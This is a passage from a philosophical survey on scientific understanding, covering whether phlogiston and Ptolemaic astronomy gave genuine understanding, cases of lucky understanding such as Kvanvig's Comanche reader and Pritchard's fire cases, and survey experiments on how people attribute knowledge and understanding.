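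Stahl's best evidence came from experiments in which phlogiston seemed to move from one substance to another. When he melted tin, a film of calx formed on it, but if he stirred in a little oil, pitch or tallow, the calx became tin again. He concluded that phlogiston had passed from the fat into the calx. He also mixed sulphuric acid with charcoal powder and obtained sulphur. Since sulphur burns and the acid does not, something inflammable seemed to have passed from the charcoal into the acid. Blumenthal and Ladyman think this interpretation was rational, given what chemists knew at the time.

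The best-known difficulty was that metals gain weight when they turn into calx. A hundred grams of tin yields about 127 grams of calx, although Stahl thought the tin lost phlogiston. He knew about the gain, and one of his explanations was that a calx is heavier because it is denser. But Robert Boyle had already known that calces are less dense than metals. In 1764 the chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is naturally light, so that a metal becomes heavier by losing it. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in gravitation would oppose him. Later phlogiston chemists generally accepted that a metal absorbs something from the air while its phlogiston escapes.

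| What phlogiston chemists claimed | Verdict | What chemists now believe |
|---|---|---|
| Burning, rusting and breathing are the same kind of process | Right | In each, electrons shift towards oxygen from another substance |
| Heating a calx with charcoal reverses the process | Right | The charcoal takes oxygen away from the metal |
| A flame in a closed jar goes out because the air has changed | Right | The air has too little oxygen left |
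| Plants make air fit for burning again | Right | They give off oxygen |
| A metal loses part of its substance when it becomes a calx | Wrong | It gains oxygen, which accounts for the added weight |
| A calx is a simpler substance than its metal | Wrong | The metal is an element and the calx is a compound |
| A calx becomes metal only if something supplies phlogiston | Wrong | Heat alone turns mercury calx into mercury |
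| Phlogiston is a real substance | Wrong | There is no such substance |

The claims they got right are not trivial. A roaring fire does not look at all like a rusting nail.

### Success in place of truth

De Regt (2015) argues that understanding phenomena is a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory need not be true, but it must be intelligible, by which he means that scientists value features of it that help them build models. This is stronger than intelligibility in Riggs's sense, since someone may find a story coherent without being able to work anything out from it.

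Astrologers can also work with their theory, so being able to work with a theory is not enough for understanding. De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, add the requirement that the theory be effective, rather than true. A theory is effective if using it reliably leads to scientific success, such as correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research. On their view, a false theory that is both intelligible and effective gives its users genuine understanding.

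An experiment by the English chemist Joseph Priestley is good evidence that phlogiston theory could pass this test. In 1783 he thought that inflammable air, the gas we call hydrogen, was pure phlogiston. If so, a calx heated in it ought to absorb the gas and turn into metal. He used a large burning lens to heat lead calx in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water. The volume of gas shrank, the water rose, and the calx turned into lead. Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist whose oxygen theory later replaced phlogiston, explained that oxygen from the calx had combined with the gas to form water. Priestley had not noticed this water because the vessel already stood over water, but he found it when he repeated the experiment over mercury.

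Priestley correctly predicted from a false theory that the calx would become metal. A smelter who heated ore with charcoal also reliably produced metal, but he could not have worked out from his recipe what an unfamiliar gas would do to the ore. De Regt and Gijsbers can therefore say that Priestley understood something the smelter did not.

De Regt and Gijsbers's standard is less clear about how much success a theory needs, and at which tasks. Phlogiston chemists could not have predicted how much calx a pound of tin would yield. In 1630 the French physician Jean Rey had argued that tin gains weight because its calx takes up air, which was closer to the truth than anything Stahl said about weight. But Stahl's theory explained a far wider range of things, and Blumenthal and Ladyman think its prestige was one reason chemists forgot work like Rey's. Rey understood better than Stahl why tin gets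 heavier, although Stahl's theory was more successful overall. De Regt and Gijsbers can accept this if they judge success question by question, but then they should say that phlogiston chemists understood some things about combustion and not others.

### Understanding the theory and understanding fire

Stahl wrote obscurely, and his follower Juncker produced a more readable and coherent account of his ideas. Juncker certainly understood phlogiston theory, as do the historians who study it today without believing it. But he could have understood the theory without understanding fire, just as a student can master Ptolemy's astronomy without understanding the heavens.

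The strictest answer is that they did not. Kevin McCain argues in *False Theories, But Accurate Explanations?* (2022) that genuine understanding requires accurate explanations. On this view, phlogiston chemists only had a picture that made sense to them. This is clearly right for some questions. If asked why tin turns to ash, Juncker would have said that it loses phlogiston, and he would have been as mistaken as the owner who wrongly blames an arsonist for his house fire.

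But Juncker could also have explained why a candle in a closed jar goes out while there is still wax left. He would have said that burning changes the air until it can no longer support a flame. This is true and explains something, even though he would have added, wrongly, that the air was full of phlogiston. Whether Juncker meets McCain's standard depends on whether we count these claims as one explanation or two.

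Ross mentions a milder description that Khalifa has discussed. On this description, phlogiston theory may have given chemists only procedural understanding, such as knowing how to conduct certain experiments, or a "proto-understanding" that prepared the way for actual understanding. Calling their understanding procedural seems to give them too little credit, because they also knew that burning and rusting are the same kind of process. "Proto-understanding" may be fair, but only if it does not imply that they knew nothing about why things burn.

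### The parts that survived

Other philosophers look for what the theory had in common with its successor. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory got the causal structure of the world partly right, and that some of its central terms can be taken to refer to real things. A good candidate is "dephlogisticated air", Priestley's name for the oxygen he produced by heating mercury calx in 1774.

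The two theories can match closely. When steam passes over red-hot iron, the iron turns to calx and inflammable air comes out. Lavoisier held that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and that the iron takes the oxygen and releases the hydrogen. Henry Cavendish held in 1784 that water is an element and that inflammable air is water combined with phlogiston. On his theory, the iron gives its phlogiston to the steam, turning it into inflammable air. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, points out that the result follows from either theory. Cavendish wrote that adding oxygen to a body "comes to the same thing" as removing its phlogiston and adding water, so experiments could hardly decide between the theories.

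*Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz 2011) uses phlogiston to illustrate a theorem that makes such matches less surprising. If a theory and its successor both succeed in some domain, then under certain natural conditions the old theory must contain expressions that were responsible for its success and that correspond to expressions in the new one. "Loses phlogiston", for example, corresponds roughly to "gives up electrons". Phlogiston chemists also thought that metals are malleable because they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier regarded metals as separate elements and had no comparable explanation of what they share. Physicists now explain malleability by loosely held electrons, which metals also lose when they rust.

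However, nobody could have noticed these resemblances without knowing about electrons. Stahl thought that a kind of earth left the metal, and he deserves no credit for a truth he never believed, though later scientists can find it in his theory. He does deserve credit for explicitly and correctly believing that burning and rusting are the same process and that charcoal can reverse it.

### Good reasons for a false theory

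Chang argues that the evidence available in the 1780s did not clearly favour Lavoisier's theory over the phlogiston theory. Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen and expected chemists to extract it from muriatic acid, which actually consists of hydrogen and chlorine. He also thought that the heat of a fire is a fluid, caloric, which is stored in oxygen gas and released when the gas condenses into a solid or liquid. But gunpowder burns without oxygen gas, and burning carbon gives off heat although its product is a gas. Chang lists more than twenty chemists and other thinkers who rejected Lavoisier's system or tried to stay neutral.

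Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that Chang's list means little without overall numbers. In France, 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 did so publicly in the 1790s, while only six kept resisting. Three of the people on Chang's list were dead by 1786. Kusch adds that chemists had strong reasons to accept Lavoisier's main claims, if we count their reasons to trust him. Lavoisier became increasingly skilled at weighing the products of reactions, whereas Priestley never obtained stable results.

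Kusch also denies that there was a single phlogiston theory. In the 1780s the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan thought inflammable air and oxygen could combine to form carbon dioxide, whereas Cavendish thought they produced only water. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791 because he knew of no decisive experiment that supported his claim. Boantza and Gal, in *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*, argue that by the end chemists who defended phlogiston were defending a set of assumptions and laboratory practices, and no longer a particular hypothesis about combustion. They did so because they thought Lavoisier was destroying chemistry's independence by reducing it to weights. So we have to ask what each chemist understood, and the answer may differ for Stahl and Cavendish.

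Chang's argument is about which theory chemists had reason to accept, so it does not show that they understood fire, even by the standards of their time. Good reasons are not enough for understanding, and this is true even if Kusch is wrong about every chemist in France. If the police give the owner of a burned house a convincing but mistaken report of arson, he is reasonable to believe it but still does not understand why his house burned.

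### From Ptolemy to Newton

Elgin uses the history of astronomy to argue that false theories can improve understanding. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and gave the Earth a circular orbit, Kepler made the orbit an ellipse, and Newton showed that gravity makes it slightly irregular. Ross extends the sequence back to the Earth-centred theory, which he thinks improved on myths in which gods move the planets.

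The strictest view can separate Ptolemy, who was wrong about which bodies orbit which, from Copernicus, who was roughly right. But it implies that Earth-centred astronomers understood no more than myth-makers did. Judging each theory by the standards of its time has the opposite problem, since it is then hard to explain why Copernicus's theory was an improvement. Astronomers in 1543 had good reasons to reject it, because the yearly shift in the stars that a moving Earth should produce was too small for them to see.

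The idea that understanding lies in the parts of a theory that survive works better, but Ptolemy's account of Mars is a difficulty for it. About every 26 months, Mars seems to stop and move backwards against the stars for a few weeks. Ptolemy explained this by supposing that Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels round a large circle about the Earth. In fact, Mars seems to move backwards because the Earth overtakes it. Ptolemy's small circle therefore corresponds to the Earth's orbit, and he got its size relative to the large circle almost exactly right.

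| Planet | Ptolemy's small circle ÷ large circle | Earth's orbit ÷ planet's orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 39.5/60 = 0.658 | 0.656 |
| Jupiter | 11.5/60 = 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Saturn | 6.5/60 = 0.108 | 0.105 |

Ptolemy measured the Earth's orbit three times without knowing that the Earth moves. His theory contained the true structure, but he did not understand why Mars appears to reverse direction. Copernicus did, because he saw that a single motion of the Earth accounts for all the epicycles, the small circles in Ptolemy's theory.

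Ross can explain this improvement easily, because Copernicus gained a true belief. He gives a similar account of the Earth-centred astronomers. They were wrong about the Sun, but they came to believe that many heavenly bodies have regular orbits and follow mechanical laws, and that gods do not push them around. To the extent that the astronomers understood the cosmos better than the myth-makers, it was only because of truths like these. Ross's examples are not ideal, since Ptolemy regarded the heavenly bodies as divine. But Ptolemy also knew that Mars goes through 37 of its backward loops in about 79 years, a truth that no myth contained. Kepler added that planets move faster when nearer the Sun, and Newton added that the force holding the Moon in its orbit also makes apples fall.

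De Regt and Gijsbers can easily explain why Kepler's theory was better. When Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun in 1631, Kepler's tables were wrong by about a sixth of a degree, while tables based on Copernicus were wrong by about five degrees. It is harder for them to explain why Copernicus's theory was better than Ptolemy's, because its predictions were on the whole no more accurate. They could reply that it let astronomers do new things, such as calculate the planets' distances from the Sun relative to the Earth's, and that it gave Kepler his starting point. This is a good reply, so a non-factive view can explain why each step was an improvement.

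Without mentioning truth, De Regt and Gijsbers's account cannot explain why the idea of a moving Earth was so fruitful. The obvious explanation is that the Earth moves. They could accept this and still hold that understanding consists in a theory's success rather than in the truth that explains that success. But we usually want to understand why Mars appears to reverse direction, as well as to predict when it will, and Copernicus explained why better than Ptolemy did, even before anyone had done anything useful with his theory.

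### If our own theories are replaced

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed phlogiston among once-successful theories that scientists have since rejected. Many philosophers take such lists as evidence that scientists will eventually reject our best theories too. Physicists already expect to replace general relativity, quantum mechanics or both, because the two conflict in extreme conditions such as the centre of a black hole. If understanding requires true central beliefs, and ours are probably false, we probably do not understand much either.

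The argument is weaker for combustion than for fundamental physics. Chemists have changed their minds about almost everything else in Lavoisier's system, but not about oxygen's role in burning. A new theory of matter would probably not change this, just as Einstein's theory of gravity did not put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system. But Lavoisier's caloric theory of where the heat comes from was false, so a strict standard that denies Priestley any understanding of fire because he believed in phlogiston may have to deny it to Lavoisier too. It is better to say that Lavoisier understood why burned metals gain weight but not why fires are hot.

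Opinions about which parts of a theory have survived can also change. Chemists now trace most of a fire's heat to the weak bond between the two atoms of an oxygen molecule, not to energy stored in the fuel. Lavoisier was therefore right to look for the source of the heat in the oxygen, although his theory of caloric was wrong.

On Ross's account, we can understand a great deal now if many of our beliefs are true, but we cannot be sure which ones are true or how many. This seems to describe our situation accurately, and Stahl was in the same position. De Regt and Gijsbers's account lets us be more certain that we understand, because a theory's past successes remain successes after scientists replace it. On their view, an engineer who uses quantum mechanics to design a transistor understands transistors, whatever physicists discover next.

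But the same reasoning would have led a chemist in 1764 to conclude that he understood how metals burn, when he did not know that they absorb oxygen. He would have known how to recover the metal without knowing why the method works. Schurz's theorem gives some reassurance that whatever makes quantum mechanics successful will have a counterpart in its replacement. But Ptolemy's ratios also had a counterpart in Copernicus's theory, and Ptolemy was completely mistaken about what they measured.

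## Does understanding survive luck that destroys knowledge?

The phlogiston chemists had good evidence for a false explanation. Conversely, a person can have a true explanation only by luck. Epistemologists usually say that she does not know why the thing happened, but some think she may still understand why.

### One accurate book among many bad ones

Kvanvig's best-known case, from 2003, is about the Comanches, who dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. A reader has learned from a book how they did it. Kvanvig argues roughly as follows:

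1. The reader can correctly answer any question about the Comanches' dominance. She does not guess, but answers from what she remembers and believes.
2. Someone who can do this understands the subject.
3. Most books on the subject are wrong. She happened to pick an accurate one and had no reason to prefer it, so her answers are true by luck, and she does not know them to be true.
4. Therefore she understands something without knowing it, and understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

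Kvanvig accepts that the reader was lucky to gain any understanding of the subject, but he thinks she still understands it. Similarly, a lottery winner is lucky to be rich but is still rich. Kvanvig thinks knowledge is different, because when we ask whether someone knows something, we are partly asking whether she is right only by chance.

He also describes a more extreme case, in which a reader's dyslexia happens to turn a book's errors into truths. Suppose the book says that the Apaches drove the Comanches off the southern plains. She swaps the two names and so correctly believes that the Comanches drove out the Apaches. If the origin of her beliefs does not matter, and all her misreadings are this fortunate, she understands the subject as well as someone who read an accurate book. This is much harder to accept, because she has no good source, and if she reads an accurate book next, her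 dyslexia may turn its truths into errors.

### Good and bad sources

Grimm points out that Kvanvig does not say whether the accurate book's author was reliable. The author might have been right by luck, after drawing his conclusions from a single example or making everything up, as the reporter Jayson Blair did in the *New York Times*. Grimm thinks that such an author does not understand why the Comanches dominated the plains, and that readers cannot understand it from him. In another version, lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact copy of a real history book. Grimm says its readers would understand how the story fits together, but would not understand the actual Comanches.

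Kvanvig could correctly reply that these readers would answer every question as well as people who had read the real book. But most people would probably agree with Grimm about the swamp, which suggests they think understanding requires more than correct answers.

If the author was careful and only the other books were bad, Grimm allows that the reader may understand. But he thinks she may then have knowledge too, which would make step 3 false. In an example he borrows from John Hawthorne, six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria, and only one of the books is right. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they choose the child whose book said Vienna rather than saying "none of them".

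Grimm adds that we would be less willing to say this if the child had already read and believed twenty books full of false information about capitals. Similarly, if the Comanche reader had just believed twenty worthless books about dinosaurs, space exploration and so on, we would hesitate to credit her with either knowledge or understanding. He concludes that our judgments about knowledge and understanding change together, so the Comanche case does not show that she has understanding without knowledge.

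### The blacksmith's chestnut

In another of Grimm's cases, the person relies on her own eyes. Becky sees a chestnut on a blacksmith's anvil. The blacksmith swings his hammer, the chestnut shatters as the hammer touches it, and Becky concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right, but only because the blacksmith forgot to heat the anvil. He normally makes it so hot that the chestnuts explode by themselves, and for fun he times his swing so that the hammer grazes each one just as it bursts. If Becky had watched one of his usual performances, she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong.

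Grimm compares Becky to the driver who sees the only real barn in an area full of painted fronts. She would have been wrong 99 times out of 100, and he thinks this is why we are reluctant to say that she understands why the chestnut shattered.

The case is less clear than he suggests. Asked whether this chestnut would have shattered if the hammer had missed, Becky would correctly say no, but she would give the same answer about the other chestnuts and be wrong each time. So she has grasped what happened to this chestnut but misunderstands what usually happens in the shop. Psychologists have since presented this case to survey participants.

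### A real firefighter and a man in fancy dress

Pritchard takes a middle position and defends it with two versions of his fire case. A homeowner, whom later writers call Nero, finds his house in flames and asks someone dressed as a firefighter what caused the fire. In the first version, she is a real firefighter and correctly tells him that a breaker box failed. But most of the people in uniform nearby are on their way to a costume party, and any of them would have given him a false answer. In the second version, Nero asks one of the partygoers, who gives him the correct explanation by luck.

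In the version with the real firefighter, Pritchard thinks that Nero does not know why his house is burning but does understand why, because he has all the true beliefs he needs and got them in the right way. His luck here is environmental. When the partygoer gives the explanation, the luck is intervening, and Pritchard thinks Nero neither knows nor understands. In a similar case from Grimm, Stan wrongly believes that he broke a vase the night before, so he blames the dog, and by chance the dog did it. Stan's roommate believes him, but Grimm thinks the roommate does not understand why the vase broke.

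Kevin Morris defended lucky understanding in 2012 against both Grimm and Pritchard. According to *Reassessing Lucky Understanding* (Belkoniene 2022), Morris takes Pritchard to assume that nobody can come to understand something by relying on a person who does not understand it, and gives several reasons to reject this assumption. He seems right to reject it. Nero's small daughter could repeat the firefighter's words to him without knowing what a breaker box is, and he would understand as well as if he had heard them directly. But her words come from someone who does understand, whereas the partygoer is only guessing. Morris needs a further argument to show that this difference does not matter.

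Morris also tries to explain why people are reluctant to say that someone who got lucky understands. He thinks they correctly notice that the person lacks knowledge, then wrongly conclude that she also lacks understanding, because we do not always distinguish the two in everyday talk. Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, objects that this explanation already assumes that understanding is not a form of knowledge. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who takes the reluctance as evidence that understanding is knowledge, so the reluctance alone supports neither side.

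Rohwer (2014), in *Lucky understanding without knowledge*, accepts that Grimm's cases are persuasive, but thinks this is because everything the person understands in them comes from a bad source. Scientists often reach understanding together, so a single bad source may supply only part of their information. Suppose ten researchers are investigating why a certain kind of house keeps catching fire. Nine work carefully, and the tenth invents a measurement that happens to be right. If they all grasp how the results fit together, it would be harsh to say that none of them understands the fires, although at least one of the beliefs they rely on is not knowledge. Rohwer concludes from his own case of collaboration that understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

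A person can understand a subject despite having some false beliefs about it, so it would be surprising if some luckily true ones prevented her from understanding it. But a defender of Grimm could say that the researchers' understanding consists only of the parts they know, just as Ross says that it consists only of the parts that are true. Whether they understand the subject would then depend largely on how central the invented measurement was.

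Alison Hills reaches a conclusion like Kvanvig's from her account of grasp as a set of abilities. On her view, a person understands why something is so if they have control over the connection between it and its explanation. A lucky person can have this control too. Hills can therefore credit Nero with understanding, no matter who told him about the breaker box, provided he can reason from what he was told.

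### The rival explanation that Fiona missed

Khalifa denies that the first of Pritchard's fire cases separates understanding from knowledge, and doubts that Nero understands at all. On his account of grasp, Nero must be able to tell a correct explanation from its rivals, but he would have believed anything a person in uniform told him. Khalifa contrasts Tommy, who can recognize real firefighters but not a good explanation, with Mira, who cannot tell firefighters from partygoers but can tell which explanation of the fire is correct, whoever offers it. Mira has a much better claim to understanding than Tommy, and Nero lacks both abilities.

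Khalifa also doubts that Nero lacks knowledge. Suppose that one in ten of the barns beside a road is real, and one in ten of the people in uniform is a firefighter. The driver and Nero then have the same chance of being right. But the driver would still think "that's a barn" if she were looking at a painted front, whereas Nero would have heard a different story from a partygoer and formed a different belief, for example that an arsonist started the fire. Khalifa thinks Nero was lucky only in the evidence he received, which doesn't prevent knowledge. He compares Nero to a bystander who sees a bank robber's mask slip but would have missed it from a slightly different place.

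Boyd points out a weakness in comparisons like this one. If the bystander had stood elsewhere, he would have had no belief about who the robber was, but if Nero had asked someone else, he would have had a false belief about the fire. There is still a good case that Nero's luck destroys knowledge.

To avoid these doubts, Khalifa designs a case more like the barns. Fiona, a firefighter, collects all the evidence she can find in the ashes of Nero's house and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. The grounding wire happened to short-circuit at the same moment. It did not cause the fire, but if it had, it would have left exactly the same evidence, and Fiona would still have blamed the breaker box.

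Khalifa argues that Fiona does not evaluate explanations reliably, because she has not ruled out a rival that could easily have been true. Scientists run controlled experiments largely to rule out such rivals. If understanding requires reliable abilities, as Pritchard thinks, Fiona does not understand why the house burned. Khalifa says that anyone who still feels she understands it to some extent should admit that a colleague who had ruled out the wire would understand it better. He concludes that lucky understanding, if it exists, is always inferior to the understanding that knowledge would give.

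Khalifa is right that Fiona's investigation was worse than her colleague's, but this does not settle whether her understanding is worse. A good investigation gives people confidence that an explanation is correct, but the explanation may be the same without that confidence.

### The one house with an old breaker box

Boyd does not take a side on whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but he argues that environmental luck destroys understanding too. We assess one of a person's beliefs when we ask whether she knows something, but when we ask whether she understands it, we assess her picture of how things are related, such as how the breaker box led to the fire. Boyd therefore thinks that Kvanvig and Pritchard chose the wrong cases. He agrees that Nero and the Comanche reader both understand. They were lucky to get true beliefs, but given those beliefs, they would have drawn the right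 connections anyway. A proper test needs someone whose picture of the connections could easily have been wrong.

His own example has Claudius come home to find every house in his neighbourhood of Rome on fire. He stops at Nero's house, where a trustworthy electrician tells him that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. Claudius knows about electricity and correctly works out that the wires overheated until the wood around them caught fire. But every other house in the city has a new kind of breaker box, which causes fires by giving off sparks that light things in the basement. If Claudius had stopped at Livia's house instead, the electrician would have told him the same thing, and he would have reached the same conclusion and been wrong.

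Boyd concludes that Claudius does not understand even why Nero's house burned down. Someone who understands an event, he says, should be able to explain every case that she takes to be relevantly similar, and Claudius would explain all the others wrongly. He also thinks that understanding an exception to a rule requires realizing that it is an exception. His example is *en passant* in chess, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. If you are told only that pawns can capture *en passant*, you do not yet understand why a strange-looking capture was legal.

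The chess example does not help Boyd much. The person who asks about the capture lacks most of the explanation, since she does not know when the rule applies. Claudius has the full explanation of Nero's fire and is wrong only about other people's houses.

Belkoniene defends Claudius on these grounds. Claudius can correctly explain any fire that really is like Nero's, and his mistake is about which fires those are. Belkoniene compares this with a discovery about crystals. X-rays passing through a crystal produce a pattern of sharp spots, which physicists explain by the regular repetition of its atoms. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and his colleagues reported a material that produced sharp spots although its atoms did not repeat regularly. Scientists learned that their explanation covered fewer materials than they had thought, but they had understood ordinary crystals all along. Belkoniene says the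 same about Becky, who understands why the one chestnut shattered although she would be wrong about the others.

The comparison with crystals is convincing, and it fits the distinction between understanding-why and objectual understanding. Claudius understands why one fire occurred but lacks objectual understanding of the fires in Rome. Boyd could reply that we do not say the driver knows that the real barn is a barn and is merely ignorant about the others. But this reply concerns knowledge, and Belkoniene claims that understanding differs from knowledge in exactly this respect.

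### Full understanding by luck

Belkoniene also rejects Khalifa's claim that lucky understanding is always inferior. In Khalifa's case, Fiona has reason to suspect the grounding wire, so she may simply have been careless. Belkoniene changes the story so that the city has given nearly every house new grounding wires that cannot short-circuit. Fiona knows this but not that Nero's house was left out, and the damage hides its old wire. Her colleague Carmen knows about the old wire and takes extra voltmeter readings to rule it out. Fiona now reasonably blames the breaker box, although she is still lucky to be right.

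In a later book, Khalifa gave four reasons why Carmen understands the fire better than Fiona. Carmen sees how more of the evidence fits together, can answer more what-if questions, has more true beliefs about the fire and has achieved more by ruling out a difficult rival explanation. Belkoniene answers that Fiona also knows what the voltmeter would show if a grounding wire had caused the fire. Carmen's extra true beliefs are about the condition of the wire, not about what burned the house. Her achievement makes her understanding better only if we already assume, with Khalifa, that understanding improves as it gets closer to knowledge.

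This is mostly persuasive. If someone asked Fiona whether a grounding wire had short-circuited in Nero's house, she would wrongly say no, so Carmen does understand the house's electrical system better. But both of them would say that a working breaker box would have saved the house, and as Khalifa describes the case, they would be right.

Belkoniene is stricter about intervening luck, and concludes that it is compatible with some understanding but never with the fullest. The argument relies on Khalifa's definition of such luck, on which a person believes a correct explanation because some other explanation is also correct. Suppose that bad wiring started a fire and spilled oil spread it. An inspector mistakes the scorch marks left by the oil for signs of bad wiring. She correctly believes that bad wiring started the fire, but she has only half the explanation, so she does not fully understand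 the fire.

However, as Belkoniene recognizes, her understanding is incomplete because she has missed the oil. If a neighbour told her that there was oil on the floor, she might have the whole explanation and still be lucky, because her belief in the bad wiring would still rest on marks that the oil made. The definition also excludes the partygoer who guesses correctly, whose case Belkoniene largely sets aside. So the argument does not show that intervening luck always limits understanding, or that Nero understood despite it.

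If luck is often harmless, why does anyone bother with careful research? Grimm raises this question, observing that we would hardly need historians and their methods if careless work could produce understanding. Belkoniene answers that scientists want to understand a phenomenon and also to be certain that the explanation they rely on is correct. A simpler answer is that careless historians are usually wrong, so readers who want to understand the Comanches need careful ones, even if a lucky guess would have done as well.

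### Misleading evidence against a good source

Knowledge can also be lost through bad luck. Suppose Nero learns the cause of the fire from a real firefighter, with no partygoers nearby. The next day a neighbour he trusts tells him, honestly but mistakenly, that the firefighter was an impostor. Most epistemologists would say that Nero no longer knows what caused the fire, because he now has good reason to doubt his only source. Hills and Finnur Dellsén claim that such evidence does not destroy understanding. Nero can still say how the breaker box led to the fire and what would have prevented it.

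Dellsén's more radical view, that understanding requires neither justification nor belief, has a problem. Suppose that another owner has no idea why her house burned and lists five possible causes, one of which is a faulty breaker box. She too can say how a faulty box would have led to the fire and what would have prevented it. If the box did cause the fire, she has a true explanation on her list and can reason from it, but she has only a how-possibly explanation and does not understand why the house burned. If the neighbour's story makes Nero treat his explanation as only one possibility among several, he seems to be in the same position.

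If Nero ignores the neighbour and keeps using his own explanation, the claim is more plausible. He is being unreasonable, but he is right about the fire and can reason about it as well as he could the day before. Belkoniene would probably disagree, because on that account a person understands only if she can reasonably expect her explanation to be correct. So someone can hold that understanding survives luck and still deny that it survives misleading evidence.

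### Where the luck falls

The cases are easier to compare if we ask what was lucky in each and whether the person would explain similar things correctly.

| Case | What was lucky | Would the person go on correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche reader | The facts she received | Yes, on any question about the Comanches' dominance |
| Dyslexic reader | The facts she received | Yes, until she reads another book |
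| Nero and the real firefighter | The facts he received | Yes, about other fires that start in this way |
| Nero and the partygoer | The facts he received | Yes, about other fires that start in this way |
| Becky | The connection she drew | No, about the blacksmith's other chestnuts |
| Claudius | The connection he drew | No, about the other houses in Rome |
| Fiona, in Khalifa's version | The connection she drew | No, if a shorted wire causes the next fire |

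When the luck is in the connection, as it is for Becky, Claudius and Fiona, we can be confident that they do not understand the wider subject. Becky does not understand how chestnuts shatter in that shop. Whether she understands why this one shattered depends on whether understanding a single event requires a person to recognize others like it. Grimm and Boyd in effect say that it does. Belkoniene's answer is better, because the question is about this chestnut, and Becky can correctly say what would have happened to it if things had been different.

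When the luck is in the facts, the person can normally still go on correctly. This explains why Kvanvig, Pritchard and Boyd all credit the lucky reader of a good book with understanding, and why even Grimm allows it. It doesn't settle whether she also knows, and so whether understanding can exist without knowledge.

It also doesn't settle the case of the partygoer. Nero has the same true beliefs and the same abilities whether a firefighter or a partygoer told him about the breaker box. Anyone who thinks he understands in only one of these cases must hold that understanding depends on where true beliefs come from, and not just on what a person can do with them. One reason to be suspicious of our reluctance to credit him with understanding is that the most outlandish cases, such as the book from the swamp, require thousands of coincidences and are hard to take seriously, while a correct guess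 about one fire requires only one. But a person who wants to understand something usually has more questions, and then the source of the answers matters. If Nero asks the firefighter whether the rest of his wiring is safe, she can probably tell him, while the partygoer would have to guess again.

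## What do survey participants say about lucky understanding?

Kvanvig expects us to agree that his Comanche reader understands without knowing, and Grimm expects us to hesitate to say that Becky understands why the chestnut shattered. Both rely partly on claims about what people would say. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested such claims by asking people in five experiments, reported in *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (2018).

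They began by describing four ways in which people might use the words "know" and "understand", and argued that each would be useful for something:

- Luck might rule out both knowledge and understanding, as Grimm holds. Both words would then pick out people who would probably be right in similar circumstances too.
- Luck might rule out knowledge only, as Kvanvig holds. "Understands" could then be praise for someone whose beliefs make sense together, whatever the origin of those beliefs.
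- Luck might rule out understanding only. Wilkenfeld and his co-authors know of nobody who defends this, but it would make sense if people cared only whether a knower has the right answer, and turned to those who understand for advice.
- Luck might rule out neither, if people care mainly about having the right answer.

### Becky, Richard and Rebecca

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a story and rated their agreement with statements about its main character, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

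In the first experiment, 154 people each read one of four stories about Becky and rated either "Becky knows why the chestnut exploded" or "Becky understands why the chestnut exploded". In the ordinary story, the blacksmith's hammer breaks the chestnut, as it usually does in that shop. In the false-belief story, heat has already burst it. In the lucky story, heat usually bursts the chestnuts just before the hammer lands, but this time the blacksmith swings a few milliseconds early, so the hammer breaks the chestnut. In the hallucination story, the hammer breaks the chestnut as usual, but Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match what is in front of her.

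Participants rated Becky about as highly in the lucky story as in the ordinary one. Their ratings fell to around the middle of the scale when she was hallucinating, and to near the bottom when her belief was false. Ratings did not differ detectably between statements about knowledge and statements about understanding in any of the stories.

People might distinguish knowledge from understanding if they had to consider both at once, so in the second experiment 46 people rated both statements for either the lucky story or the hallucination. The results were the same. In a variant that used "knows that" and "understands that", the average ratings were 6.62 for knowledge and 6.50 for understanding in the lucky story, and 4.22 and 4.33 in the hallucination.

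The third experiment was about a character who, according to Kvanvig, has understanding but not knowledge. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a man, Richard, who has true beliefs about almost everything and can explain the orbit of Mercury. Participants gave him high ratings for both understanding and knowledge, only slightly lower than those for a version of Richard who had learned physics in the usual way.

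The last two experiments used Kvanvig's example. In one, Rebecca happens to pick a library's only accurate book about the Comanches. In the other, the author of her book hallucinated everything in it, but by chance it is all true. Participants rated whether she knows and whether she understands why the Comanches dominated the plains, and did the same for the history of their dominance.

The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

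| Experiment | People | Stories compared | Effect of the story | Knowledge compared with understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | Becky: ordinary, lucky, hallucinating, wrong | 0.73 | No detectable difference |
| 2 | 46 | Becky: lucky, hallucinating | 0.27 | No detectable difference |
| 3 | 80 | Richard: educated, made by lightning | 0.13 | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 82 | Rebecca: many good books, one good book | None detected | Knowledge higher (0.13) |
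| 5 | 98 | Rebecca: careful author, hallucinating author | 0.13 | Knowledge higher (0.15) |

The first figure is so large partly because one of the four stories involved a false belief. In the last experiment, luck lowered ratings for understanding the Comanches' history but had no detectable effect on ratings for knowing it, which is the opposite of what Kvanvig predicts. This is weak evidence for the third pattern, because the difference disappeared when 107 other people had to choose whether Rebecca "really" knew or understood or "only thought" she did.

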